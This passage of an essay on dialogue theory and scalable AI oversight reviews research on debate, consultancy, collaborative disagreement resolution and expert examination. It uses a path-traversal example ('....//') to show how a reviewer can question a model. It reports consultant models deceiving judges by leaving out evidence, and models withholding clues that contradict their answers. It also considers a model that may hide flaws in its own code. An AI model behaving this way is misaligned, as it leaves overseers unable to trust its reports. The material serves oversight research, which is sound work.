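Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025), in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, illustrate this with an invented medical consultation. A patient is tired, has dry skin and has gained weight. A psychologist suggests depression, and a general practitioner asks him to justify this. An endocrinologist notes that the patient lacks the headaches and back pain common in depression, and proposes an underactive thyroid instead. The psychologist accepts that she might be right and suggests tests to help settle the question. When the others want to close the discussion, he objects that nobody has responded to one of his proposed tests. All three agree to close only after they have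 discussed that test and he has dropped it.

In Prakken's system, asking "why" challenges a claim. Shaheen and colleagues have separate moves for requesting an explanation of something the asker accepts, a justification of something the asker doubts, and a clarification of an unfamiliar term. A judge who reads a transcript with these moves can tell a doubt from a request for help.

### Cumulativeness

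Walton considers cumulativeness the most important characteristic of the ideal inquiry. Once the participants accept a statement as true, it stays accepted until the inquiry closes. If Cₜ is the set of accepted statements after move t, then Cₜ ⊆ Cₜ₊₁ for every t, and nobody can use the "retract" move from the commitment-store table. Persuasion needs that move because a participant who has accepted something demonstrably false must withdraw it.

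An inquiry is cumulative, like a mathematical proof, so a reviewer who has checked an early step never has to return to it. Walton compares inquiry to what Aristotle called a demonstration, where the premises must be better known than the conclusion and circular arguments are impossible.

Strict cumulativeness makes an early mistake permanent. If the two models start by accepting that the cleaning function removes every "../", and one of them later discovers the "....//" attack, they cannot withdraw the false premise. The ideal works only if the participants accept nothing until they have proved it, and with incomplete or conflicting evidence they would hardly get started. Walton agrees that cumulativeness fails in such settings and treats it as one end of a spectrum. Inquiry is typically cooperative across that spectrum. Even the formal inquiry system that Black and Hunter designed for medicine,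 where knowledge is often inconsistent, assumes that participants' beliefs don't change during the dialogue, an assumption they wanted to relax.

Once participants can withdraw statements, they need to know what else rested on them. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, describe a record that keeps track of this. Each model lists its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, links each item to the items it depends on, and gives each one a strength between 0 and 1. An item v can't be stronger than the weakest item u that it depends on:

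s(v) ≤ min s(u).

Suppose "the feature is safe" depends on "the function catches every dangerous name", which has a strength of 0.9. If the models lower that strength to 0.1 after trying "....//", the program caps the conclusion's strength at 0.1 too. Giovannelli and Kent built the record for models that cross-examine each other, but it would be just as useful in an inquiry. The models choose the initial strengths themselves, so the record can show only that their beliefs are consistent with each other.

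### The case for replacing persuasion

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want people and AI systems to reason together about decisions that involve human values. In one of their examples, an assistant proposes a holiday in Dubai or Miami. The user prefers Miami and, when asked why, cites an Amnesty International report on labour practices in Dubai. The assistant learns something about her values that it can use again. It may also point out a contradiction, such as appealing to an unqualified right to life while supporting the death penalty, so that she can refine her principle. The assistant should explore the question with her without pushing her towards a particular answer.

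They argue that persuasion, the focus of most formal research on dialogue, is the wrong model for this because it is adversarial and zero-sum. Modgil's earlier paper, *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, draws support from Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's psychological theory that human reasoning evolved for producing and evaluating arguments in communication. People who reason alone tend to look for support for what they already believe, but they do better in groups whose members share an interest in finding the truth.

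This evidence doesn't clearly favour inquiry over debate. According to the theory, groups do better because people defend their own claims and criticise other people's, as they do in a debate. Inquiry differs from debate because its participants share an interest in the truth, and a developer can't create that interest just by choosing a cooperative protocol.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues explicitly assume that participants are honest and exhaustive (they make every contribution that the protocol allows). A dialogue needs this to establish exactly those claims that the participants' pooled beliefs justify. They consider the assumption reasonable because the participants have collaborative aims. Modgil's earlier version of it, "logically perfect play", requires participants to make every permitted argument that they can construct from what has been said.

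These idealisations are convenient for a person planning a holiday. In oversight, though, the judge also has to find out whether the model is honest, and calling the conversation an inquiry doesn't settle that. Exhaustiveness is a problem even with honest models, since a model that fails to think of "....//" leaves the reviewer with a false sense of security. Guarantees that hold even when a model lies require a different kind of protocol.

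### Collaborative Disagreement Resolution step by step

In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues tested a form of cooperative reasoning designed for oversight. They took the idea from human mediation, where a mediator helps two parties to resolve a dispute instead of deciding it for them. Their method, Disagreement Resolution, revolves around the *crux*, a disputed premise, inference or subquestion behind the disagreement. It works as follows:

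1. Two models answer a multiple-choice question separately and write down their reasoning. The method applies only if their answers differ.
2. Each model reads the other's answer and reasoning. It lists every specific conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption, and says whose argument is stronger on that point or whether they are tied.
3. Each model updates its belief about which answer is right and reports low, medium or high confidence.
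4. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, then rewrites its reasoning to include anything it has accepted.
5. The discussion stops as soon as the answers match, or after five turns.
6. The judge considers the final positions and chooses an answer.

For the download feature, the crux might be whether the cleaning function runs once or repeats until no "../" is left. The models can settle this by reading a few lines of code. If they can't, the reviewer at least has a narrower question than whether the whole feature is safe.

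One test question shows how debate prevents a model from switching to a better answer. The task is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and to identify the correct intermediate result. GPT-4o chose 6, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, since (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. By the fourth round, GPT-4o admitted that its opponent's solution was valid, but it kept defending 6 because it couldn't switch. The judge still got the answer right. In Disagreement Resolution, GPT-4o would have been free to adopt 3/7 as soon as it saw the solution.

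Unlike participants in an inquiry, the models and the judge in Disagreement Resolution cannot conclude that the evidence is insufficient. The models may call a conflict a tie, but they and the judge must still choose one of the listed answers.

### What the experiment found

Jiang and colleagues compared Disagreement Resolution with a debate between fixed positions and with two independent consultants, who each wrote five rounds of arguments without seeing the other's. They used two pairs of models and 620 questions from three difficult benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (many more disciplines), and Humanity's Last Exam. On every question, the two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

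| Model pair | Judge alone | Better model alone | Two independent consultants | Debate | Disagreement Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 64.4 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 64.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 |
| Overall | 19.6 | 64.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of model pair, judge and benchmark, and the gain was statistically significant in eight of them. However, debate was a weak baseline, because judges were right slightly less often after a debate than if they had picked one of the two proposed answers at random. Disagreement Resolution also did worse than two independent consultants when the models were GPT-4o and Claude.

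The comparison with the better model alone is less favorable. If the judge had ignored the discussion and always accepted the answer of the better model in each pair, accuracy would have been 64.6%. A judge might not know in advance which model is better, although a record of past answers would help. To check whether the difference in strength between the models explained their result, Jiang and colleagues took a sample in which each model was right about half the time. Disagreement Resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations, so its advantage over debate doesn't come merely from one model being stronger.

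It is less clear what the judge contributed. Leaving out a few rare cases, Jiang and colleagues' formula for the judge's accuracy comes down to

accuracy ≈ P(both models end up right) + P(they still disagree) × q,

where q is the judge's chance of picking the right answer from the two that remain. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini then adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, even though its instructions told it to check the reasoning and allowed it to overrule the models. The second term of the formula almost vanishes, and the judge's ability along with it.

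Jiang and colleagues see this as an advantage for weak judges, and in one sense it is, because a judge who can't follow the argument does well to copy the answer of two competent models that have corrected each other. But such a judge provides no oversight. With GPT-4o and Claude as the models, the weakest judges were 6.3 percentage points more accurate with Disagreement Resolution than with debate, while the stronger judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. The formula suggests this is because a better judge benefits more from a debate, where the disagreement always remains, but has almost nothing left to decide after a consensus. A code reviewer who can run the "....//" attack on a test copy may be closer to the stronger judges.

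The study also did not test dishonest models, though Jiang and colleagues write that debate and Disagreement Resolution are similarly vulnerable to them. Disagreement Resolution may be more vulnerable. In a debate, a lying model faces an opponent who gains by exposing the lie. In Disagreement Resolution, if a liar persuades an honest model to agree, nobody is left to object, and the judges in this experiment accepted nearly everything the models agreed on.

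### Agreement traps

Jiang and colleagues call it an *agreement trap* when both models settle on the wrong answer. In their experiment, one model always started with the right answer, so an agreement trap means that this model switched to the other model's wrong answer during the discussion.

When GPT-4o and Claude discussed questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the judges were right only about 38% of the time, while Claude alone had been right on 63.6% of the same questions. The models nearly always agreed and the judges nearly always followed them, so roughly six in ten of these discussions must have ended in an agreement trap.

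In the balanced sample, the models would end up right about half of the time if discussion made no difference on average. Their accuracy was between 60% and 77% on GPQA and SuperGPQA, but between 34% and 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest benchmark. Discussion helped on questions within the models' reach, but it made no difference or did harm on the hardest ones, where a judge most needs help.

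A judge who reads the transcript would struggle to recognise a trap, because the models' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Jiang and colleagues converted low, medium and high confidence into probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, then took the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it was almost as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers.

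Across all their moves, the four models averaged between 0.24 and 0.27, while a model that always said "medium" would score 0.25. In the theory behind the method, Jiang and colleagues prove that both models end up right with probability at least 1 − 8β, where β is the average squared difference. With β at 0.25, this bound is −1, which guarantees nothing, so the case for Disagreement Resolution rests on the experiment.

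#### Why models agree on wrong answers

Models can make the same mistake before any discussion begins. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a comparison of 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Jiang and colleagues' method needs a disagreement to start, so it would not run in these cases. If both models rate the cleaning function as adequate, the method will not alert the reviewer to it.

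Conformity is another cause. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models that could reliably solve the tasks conformed to a group's answer only 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment. But each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for it, which fits the results on Humanity's Last Exam.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, use a simple mathematical model to explain when a group can recover from a wrong majority. Each member has a private answer and a public one. If the majority disagrees with a member's private answer, the member hides its dissent with probability c, and having done so, it adopts the majority's answer privately with probability a. Dissent that members do voice makes others reconsider. The net rate at which this moves members from the wrong answer to the right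 one is γ. A small minority with the right answer grows if

(1 − c)γ > ca,

or equivalently if c is below the critical value c* = γ/(γ + a). In one of their illustrations, γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, so the group can recover only if its members hide their dissent less than about 55% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models, on tasks where a group had to pool private clues to find the answer. Models hid their dissent less often when told to answer honestly and more often when told that cohesion was important. Discussion helped less as hidden dissent rose further above the critical value.

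Models that reason at length before answering hid their dissent less but adopted the majority's answer more readily. They also shared clues that supported their own answer and withheld clues that contradicted it, as an advocate would, although nobody had assigned them a side. This selective sharing could mislead a reviewer in a group of any size. The critical value exists only if each member sees at least three others, so it doesn't apply directly to two models reviewing code.

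Discussion may achieve little even without pressure to conform. Giovannelli and Kent cite earlier work in which exchanging arguments did not, on average, move models towards the right answer, and majority voting accounted for most of the apparent gains. Models also became more confident from round to round. Jiang and colleagues' balanced sample partly conflicts with this, since discussion helped on two of the three benchmarks.

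*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports premature consensus in 1,913 records of models working in groups, including cases where the group stopped with code it had not verified. In a related failure, the models appear to agree but have left a conflict unresolved. In a code review, the models could guard against both by running every proposed attack before dropping it and listing the objections they withdrew. The reviewer could also question each model separately, as Mansuri and colleagues did to measure private answers, and compare the replies with what the models told each other.

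### Seeking consensus and seeking the truth

Agreement traps raise the question of whether models should aim for agreement at all. Inquiry aims at proof, and agreement is at most a sign of proof. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) use a separate design for each goal. They compared three ways for pairs of models to detect errors in another model's work: competitive debate, discussion aimed at consensus, and a collaborative method they liken to Walton and Krabbe's inquiry.

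When the models aimed for consensus, they scored close to the average of their results alone, because the stronger model often gave up a correct judgment. In the collaborative version, the models did not have to agree, but they had to supply missing evidence, accept each other's correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims, while a program checked their quotations. On average, only this version beat the better model working alone, on a score that gives most weight to finding every error. In competitive debate, four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points below their better model working alone.

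These results support letting models attack their own arguments. The accompanying theory is less persuasive. Chen and colleagues prove that collaboration does at least as well as competition, but they compare the best equilibrium of the collaborative game with the worst equilibrium of the competitive one. They also define the collaborators' reward as the information each message adds about the right answer. Nobody can calculate this reward without knowing the answer, so in the experiment they just told the models to collaborate.

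Researchers in education have studied a similar choice with people. They usually contrast persuasion with "deliberative" dialogue, in which people argue to reach a conclusion together instead of defending one. In the typology used here, deliberation means deciding what to do, so two students trying to agree on whether a claim is true are closer to an inquiry, though without its high standard of proof.

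In *Argumentation as a Collaborative Enterprise*, Felton and Crowell (2022) paired 314 people who disagreed about capital punishment and had them discuss it in an online chat. About half were first-year university students, and the rest were graduate students in law or science with more experience of arguing. The researchers told some pairs to reach a consensus and others to persuade each other.

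When pairs sought consensus, they more often reviewed where the discussion stood, qualified their positions, and accepted or rejected proposals. Among the first-year students, those who tried to persuade made more new claims, often without answering what their partner had just said. The experienced arguers asked for more elaboration and restated their partner's views more often, whatever their instructions. The study doesn't show which goal leads to the truth, because it didn't measure learning and questions about capital punishment have no agreed correct answer.

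Felton and Crowell review earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, middle-school science students who sought consensus learned more and reasoned more critically than those who tried to persuade. In another, by Asterhan, Butler and Schwarz, undergraduates who tried to persuade were more competitive but produced more critical reasoning. Thiebach, Mayweg-Paus and Jucks found that people who looked for similarities between their views were liable to accept ideas without examining them, and recommended directing attention to the differences. Searching for a crux does that, but Jiang and colleagues' models still fell into agreement traps.

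## Information-seeking: a person questions one model

Someone who uses a language model usually has no second model to argue or work with the first. They ask a question, read the answer and perhaps ask another, which looks like an information-seeking dialogue. Krabbe and van Laar (2007), in *About Old and New Dialectic*, describe the goal of such a dialogue as evening out an unequal distribution of knowledge. Reasoning in it serves to explain. A student who follows a teacher's proof could accept the theorem on the teacher's authority, but the proof helps her understand why it is true.

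A reviewer who asks a model whether its code change is safe can't easily accept the answer on the model's authority, because she has to decide whether the model deserves that authority.

### Asking, consulting and examining

Information-seeking covers at least three activities, and they require different amounts of trust.

- In plain question and answer, the reviewer asks which function handles file names. The reply tells her where to look, and she can open the file and see.
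- In an expert consultation, she asks whether the download feature is safe and accepts the reply because the model knows more about security than she does. The answer is only as good as the model's standing as an expert.
- In an examination, she tests whether the model knows what it claims to know. She might ask what the cleaning function does to a certain file name, even though she could run the function herself.

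The same question can belong to any of these. For example, "Does the function remove every '../'?" is a consultation if the reviewer believes the reply and an examination if she checks it against a test.

Theorists have classified examination dialogues in different ways. Walton and Krabbe called examination a kind of inquiry in 1995. Walton later put job interviews under information-seeking and the testing of experts under persuasion. Krabbe and van Laar hold that all of these dialogues are really about whether the examinee deserves the pass, the job or the status of expert. They treat an examination as persuasion if the examinee defends a claim to competence, and as inquiry if the examinee is open-minded about it. On their view, questioning a model is persuasion if the model has asserted "no security flaw" and defends that answer, and inquiry if the model helps the reviewer find out how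 well it detects such flaws.

### Aristotle's test for would-be experts

Krabbe and van Laar find an early form of examination in Aristotle, who called it *peirastic*, meaning that it tests someone. It follows the format of debates in Plato's Academy, in which an Answerer chooses a thesis. A Questioner gets the Answerer to admit a series of premises, then tries to deduce the opposite of the thesis from them.

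In a peirastic discussion, the Questioner is a layperson and the Answerer claims to be an expert. The premises are things the Answerer says anyone who knows the subject must know. The layperson doesn't have to know whether they are true. An impostor will try to answer as a real expert would, and the layperson only has to notice when the answers contradict the thesis.

This approach is appealing for a weaker overseer because spotting a contradiction takes much less knowledge than judging the thesis. But a contradiction shows only that at least one of the answers is wrong, not which one. An expert whose mistaken beliefs are consistent with each other will also pass the test.

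The Questioner can also make an examination go wrong. Krabbe and van Laar warn that a skilled Questioner may use tricks to refute a real expert, which turns the examination into an eristic dialogue. The risk is greater with language models because they tend to agree with what the user seems to believe. When a reviewer presses a model until it withdraws a correct answer, the exchange tests the model's compliance more than its knowledge.

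### Critical questions for an expert opinion

A consultation relies on an argument from expert opinion: an expert in some field asserts a claim in that field, so it is reasonable to accept the claim. *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) lists six critical questions that Walton proposed for testing such an argument. The table applies them to the model that wrote the download feature.

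| Critical question | Applied to the model | Can the reviewer answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is the model as an expert? | Partly, from its record on earlier changes |
| Field | Does its expertise cover this kind of security flaw? | Partly, if the record includes path traversal |
| Opinion | What did it assert, and does that imply "no security flaw"? | Yes, from the transcript |
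| Trustworthiness | Is it honest and careful? | Hardly at all from the conversation |
| Consistency | Do other experts agree? | Yes, but other models may share its blind spots |
| Backup evidence | What evidence supports the assertion? | Yes, if she can read or run the evidence herself |

The opinion question is easy to overlook. If the model wrote only that its function deletes "../" wherever it occurs, the reviewer herself inferred that the feature is safe.

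A track record helps with the first two questions, but it includes only the flaws that somebody eventually found, so a model that writes very subtle flaws could have an excellent record. The trustworthiness question is harder still. The reviewer might consider a human expert's professional reputation or conflicts of interest. The nearest equivalent for a model is what its training rewarded, which she usually can't see.

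So the most useful question a weaker overseer can ask is what evidence supports the model's answer. When she checks that evidence, she no longer relies on the model's standing, and the dialogue changes from a consultation to an examination.

### How consultancy turns into persuasion

In consultancy, the judge seeks information from a consultant, as in a consultation. In the original version, though, the consultant is assigned an answer and tries to persuade the judge of it, as in a persuasion dialogue. The judge has no opposing view to defend, so nobody argues for the other side.

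Rewarding a model whenever a person approves its answer gives it the same incentive to persuade as assigning it a side. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy in 2023 as a worst case of training on human approval.

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, they recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions concerned science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters, hidden from the judge as in Khan and colleagues' later experiment. In each turn, the consultant could write up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 of verified quotations. The judge asked questions, gave a probability for each answer, and chose when to stop. The judge's score was

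log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge prolonged the session.

Judges were right in 74% of the 96 sessions with human consultants, ten percentage points lower than in debates between people. Consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the sessions that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

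These consultants hid the evidence by leaving passages out, not by saying little. On average, consultants quoted 402 characters of the story per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters combined. The judge couldn't see which passages were missing, and there was no opposing debater to point them out. The average score was −1.24, worse than the −1 a judge would have scored by staying at 50% and stopping at once.

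GPT-4 was a less dangerous consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one, apparently because its lies were clumsy enough to catch. This probably reflects the models of 2023 more than consultancy itself, since Khan and colleagues later found that judges did worse as consultants became more persuasive.

More recent results also suggest that an assigned consultant pulls the judge towards its side regardless of the truth. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% after a consultancy. When they gave it a false belief, its accuracy rose from 11% to 21%. With no assigned belief, it fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. On school mathematics problems, *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* found that the incentive to tell the truth grew with model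 capability in debate, but not in consultancy.

### When the model chooses its own answer

In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for instead of being assigned one. Fabien Roger's original 2024 proposal also involved training the model on how far it convinced the evaluator. Most experiments leave out this training, so they don't test a model that has learned to persuade its evaluator.

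In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues let 192 people question a GPT-3.5 model about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each person answered four two-choice questions. The model's first answer was right on exactly three of the four, and people knew it was usually but not always right. The researchers also taught them to cross-examine the model by asking for specific facts first, putting each possible answer to it as a separate true-or-false question in a fresh conversation, and requesting detailed reasoning.

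Accuracy after the conversation was 71%. People would have reached 75% by accepting the model's first answer every time.

The 192 cases where the model's first answer was wrong are more telling. People got 72 of them right. In 20 of the 72, the model gave the right answer when the participant asked. In 40, people drew contradictions out of the model or worked out the answer from what their questions revealed. People therefore corrected about one in five of the model's errors by examining it in this way. Recchia and colleagues doubt that even this will last, because looking for contradictions won't expose a model that deceives skillfully or makes consistent mistakes.

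They also reanalysed a more encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a model outperformed both the model alone and people working without it. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. People may have succeeded largely by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy stops working once the model knows everything the person knows.

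In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes per question to check GPT-4's written arguments through web research. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had generated to help them check its answer. Experts judged that at least one of these questions would probably point towards the truth whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong. Accuracy did not differ significantly, at 73% with the list and 74% without it. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

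Model judges have the same difficulty. Elasky and colleagues found that when a model defended its own solution, judges became more likely to approve it whether or not it was correct. Questions help a judge only if it can use the answers, and in preliminary tests, letting the judge ask them made no significant difference to accuracy.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

An explanation could give the judge something to check or merely make the answer more convincing. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed five groups of 25 people science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers, half of which were wrong. The participants had finished secondary school but could rarely solve such problems.

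| Shown with the model's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Arguments on both sides helped them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments could be due to chance. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants who read arguments for both answers before questioning the model also did better in the cases where the model was wrong.

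People were also poor judges of what they could learn from an explanation. They rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards.

Persuasive explanations can sway people even on subjects they know well. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of answers to commonsense questions and found that model-written arguments could make people rate implausible answers as more plausible.

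Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave people logic questions from the American law-school admission test, along with a model's answers, which were right 60% of the time. People replaced a wrong answer with the right one 27.5% of the time without an explanation and 47.5% of the time with a model-written one. With explanations, they also followed more of the correct answers, and their overall accuracy was 72.5%, higher than the model's.

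On visual puzzles, the explanations had no such benefit. People corrected 16.2% of wrong answers when they saw a model-written explanation and 37.5% when they saw the model's probabilities instead, though this difference could be due to chance. In a separate test with the same kind of puzzle, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate.

One likely reason for the contrast is that the text of a logic question contains all its premises, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against it. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, cited by Zhang and colleagues, that AI assistance improves decisions only when it makes the answer easier to verify. An explanation of the download feature should therefore point to particular lines of code and inputs, because a fluent account of why the design is secure gives the reviewer little to verify.

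### Critiques from a model

Critiques can also help a person question one model. They point out possible flaws, which gives the person specific questions to ask. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports an earlier result in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques.

Critics also make mistakes, such as reporting flaws that don't exist, so the reviewer must check their reports. *FindTheFlaws* argues for testing critiques on solutions whose errors experts have already confirmed. A software team could test a critic on old code changes whose flaws it has since discovered before relying on the critic to review new changes.

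People can also assess a model's critique. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a small model answered 46.1% of a set of Chinese university-entrance mathematics questions correctly. People who critiqued its answers were right 53.1% of the time, and those who critiqued a model's critique were right 56.3% of the time. The gains are modest, but on an English test with a larger model, people who assessed critiques also took less time (15 minutes) than those who answered the questions themselves (22 minutes).

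### Examining the code change

Suppose the reviewer can question only the model that wrote the download feature. The feature's cleaning function still deletes "../" from each file name in a single pass, and she hasn't heard of the "....//" attack. She could examine the model with five questions.

| Question | What it could reveal | What she can check without trusting the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which attackers and which files does "no security flaw" cover? | A claim narrower than it sounds | Nothing yet, but the reply commits the model to a definite claim |
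| 2. Which lines handle a file name between the customer's request and the opening of the file? | A route that skips the cleaning function | She can follow the lines and search for other places that open files |
| 3. What must any safe download feature do with a file name? | A standard that the model's own code fails to meet | She can look up the standard and compare it with the code |
| 4. Does cleaning a name twice ever give a different result from cleaning it once? | A dangerous name that survives the first pass | She can run the function on many names |
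| 5. In a fresh conversation: can you find a file name that gets outside the documents folder? | An attack that the model did not mention when defending its change | She can try any name it suggests on a test copy |

The third question is the most Aristotelian. Suppose the model replies that a safe feature must confirm, after all cleaning, that the final path is still inside the documents folder. The reviewer may not have known this before, but she can see that the code never does it. The model has supplied a premise that undermines its own argument. This doesn't prove that the feature has a flaw, since the cleaning function might still catch every dangerous name.

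The fourth question can settle that. If the model answers "no", she can test the answer on all 64 six-character names made only of dots and slashes. One of them, "....//", becomes "../" after one cleaning and disappears after two. She can then add the path of another customer's invoice to that name and see whether the invoice opens.

Replies to the first question are useful only as preparation. Zhang and colleagues likewise don't count clarifications as evidence, and accept only checks with a known chance of exposing an error. The fifth question gives a conclusive result only if the model finds a working attack. If it finds none, it may lack information about the attack, or training may have led it not to reveal flaws in code it identifies as its own.

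If the model answers all five questions well, the reviewer has good reason to think it understands path traversal, and she has ruled out some attacks herself. But she still has to think of the right questions, and none of these five would expose a flaw in how another company's server rewrites file names unless the model mentioned that server in its answer to the second question.

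## Deliberation: deciding what to do with an answer

However well the model answers her five questions, the reviewer still has to decide what to do with the change. Suppose the team has repaired the cleaning function, and no file name she tries gets outside the documents folder. She still doesn't know how the other company's server rewrites file names, and the release is on Friday. She can merge the change, reject it, ask for more tests, or merge it and switch the feature on for staff only. A verdict of true or false can help her choose, but it isn't enough to settle the choice. Much oversight ends in a choice like this, including whether to release a new model.

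### The eight stages

Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons (2001), in *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues*, proposed the first formal model of a dialogue about what to do. They later published it in a journal as *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue*. The table applies the model's eight stages to the code change. A perspective is a criterion for judging options, such as cost or risk.

| Stage | What the participants do | In the code review |
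|---|---|---|
| Open | Raise a governing question | What should we do about the download feature before Friday? |
| Inform | Discuss goals, constraints, perspectives and facts | Customers want downloads, but nobody may see another customer's files |
| Propose | Suggest options | Merge now, or wait a week |
| Consider | Comment on the options from different perspectives | Merging is faster, waiting is safer |
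| Revise | Change the options, the goals or even the question, and check facts | Merge now, but for staff only until someone has tested the server |
| Recommend | Put one option to the group, which accepts it or not | The reviewer recommends the staff-only release |
| Confirm | Commit to the accepted option | Everyone on the team agrees to it |
| Close | Leave the dialogue | The reviewer merges the change |

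Participants don't have to go through the stages in this order, and they can return to earlier stages as often as they like. But they must inform before they propose, and propose before they consider, revise or recommend. They can confirm only what someone has recommended. Once everyone has confirmed an option, the dialogue must close, and anyone who wants to reconsider has to open a new one.

Hitchcock and colleagues illustrate this with a discussion of possible health risks from mobile phones. One participant suggests judging the options by degree of risk, and another by economic cost. A ban on sales has the lowest risk but a high cost, so the participant who proposed it suggests limiting the use of phones instead. Someone adds feasibility as a perspective and objects that such limits are impractical. The first participant goes back to favoring the ban.

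### Why nobody has to prove anything at the start

A deliberation opens with a question such as "Where shall we go for dinner?", so there is no claim to prove yet. Walton argues that it would make no sense to fix the proposals at the opening, since they should emerge from the discussion. Even suggesting an option doesn't commit anyone to it. In the eight-stage model, a proposal, unlike an assertion, adds nothing to the speaker's commitment store.

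Options can also change in response to objections, an idea Hitchcock and colleagues take from the philosopher Harald Wohlrapp. If someone objects that malicious relatives could abuse a law permitting euthanasia, its supporters can amend it to require that the patient be of sound mind and consent beforehand. A debater would lose by changing its answer, but in a deliberation the change may be exactly what the group needs.

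A burden of proof can still arise during deliberation. Once a participant has asserted something, anyone else may ask for a justification, and the speaker must then retract the assertion or start an embedded persuasion dialogue to defend it. For example, if the model asserts that the other company's server leaves file names unchanged and the reviewer asks it to justify this, the model has to withdraw the assertion or persuade her, perhaps with a test she can repeat. The deliberation then continues with whatever they have established. Because the burden arises only when somebody asks, a false assertion that nobody challenges can still influence the decision.

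### Choosing a restaurant

Persuasion can also be about an action, which makes it easy to confuse with deliberation. *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* (Atkinson et al., 2013) distinguishes the two using two conversations among three academics at a conference. Harry wants Thai food, Jane wants good, healthy food, and George wants good food at the lowest price.

In the persuasion version, Harry argues for the Thai Palace. He has to satisfy the others' criteria, so he tells Jane that Thai food contains lots of vegetables. George objects that they would need a taxi, which would cost about ten dollars each. Harry replies that the evening would still cost no more than one at La Zingara, an Italian restaurant. He persuades Jane and George, and they all go to the Thai Palace.

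In the deliberation version, the three work out a shared rule without anyone having to defend a restaurant. They agree that they want good food, atmosphere and wine, which excludes Nosh, a fast-food restaurant, but not the other two. Harry then suggests La Zingara because it is closer, a criterion none of them had originally, and the others agree.

The people, their preferences and the facts are the same in both versions, but the outcome is different. When Harry tries to persuade Jane and George, he bears the burden of proof and they can insist on their own criteria, but when the three deliberate, the criteria are also open to discussion.

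A poor reason also goes unchallenged in the deliberation. George counts the taxi fare against the Thai Palace, although a $15 meal there plus the $10 fare costs the same as a $25 meal at La Zingara. Harry had a reason to point this out when he was defending the Thai Palace, but nobody has one in the deliberation.

### What happened in 30 medical consultations

Real deliberations are often incomplete. In *Applying a deliberation model to the analysis of consultations in haemophilia*, a study that Walton describes, Lamiani, Bigi and colleagues (2017) coded 30 check-ups using a simpler three-stage model. A complete deliberation had to include a clear statement of the problem, arguments involving both doctor and patient, and an explicit commitment by the patient.

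Only 22 of the 43 deliberations were complete. The other 21 lacked some or all of the argumentation, the patient's commitment, or both.

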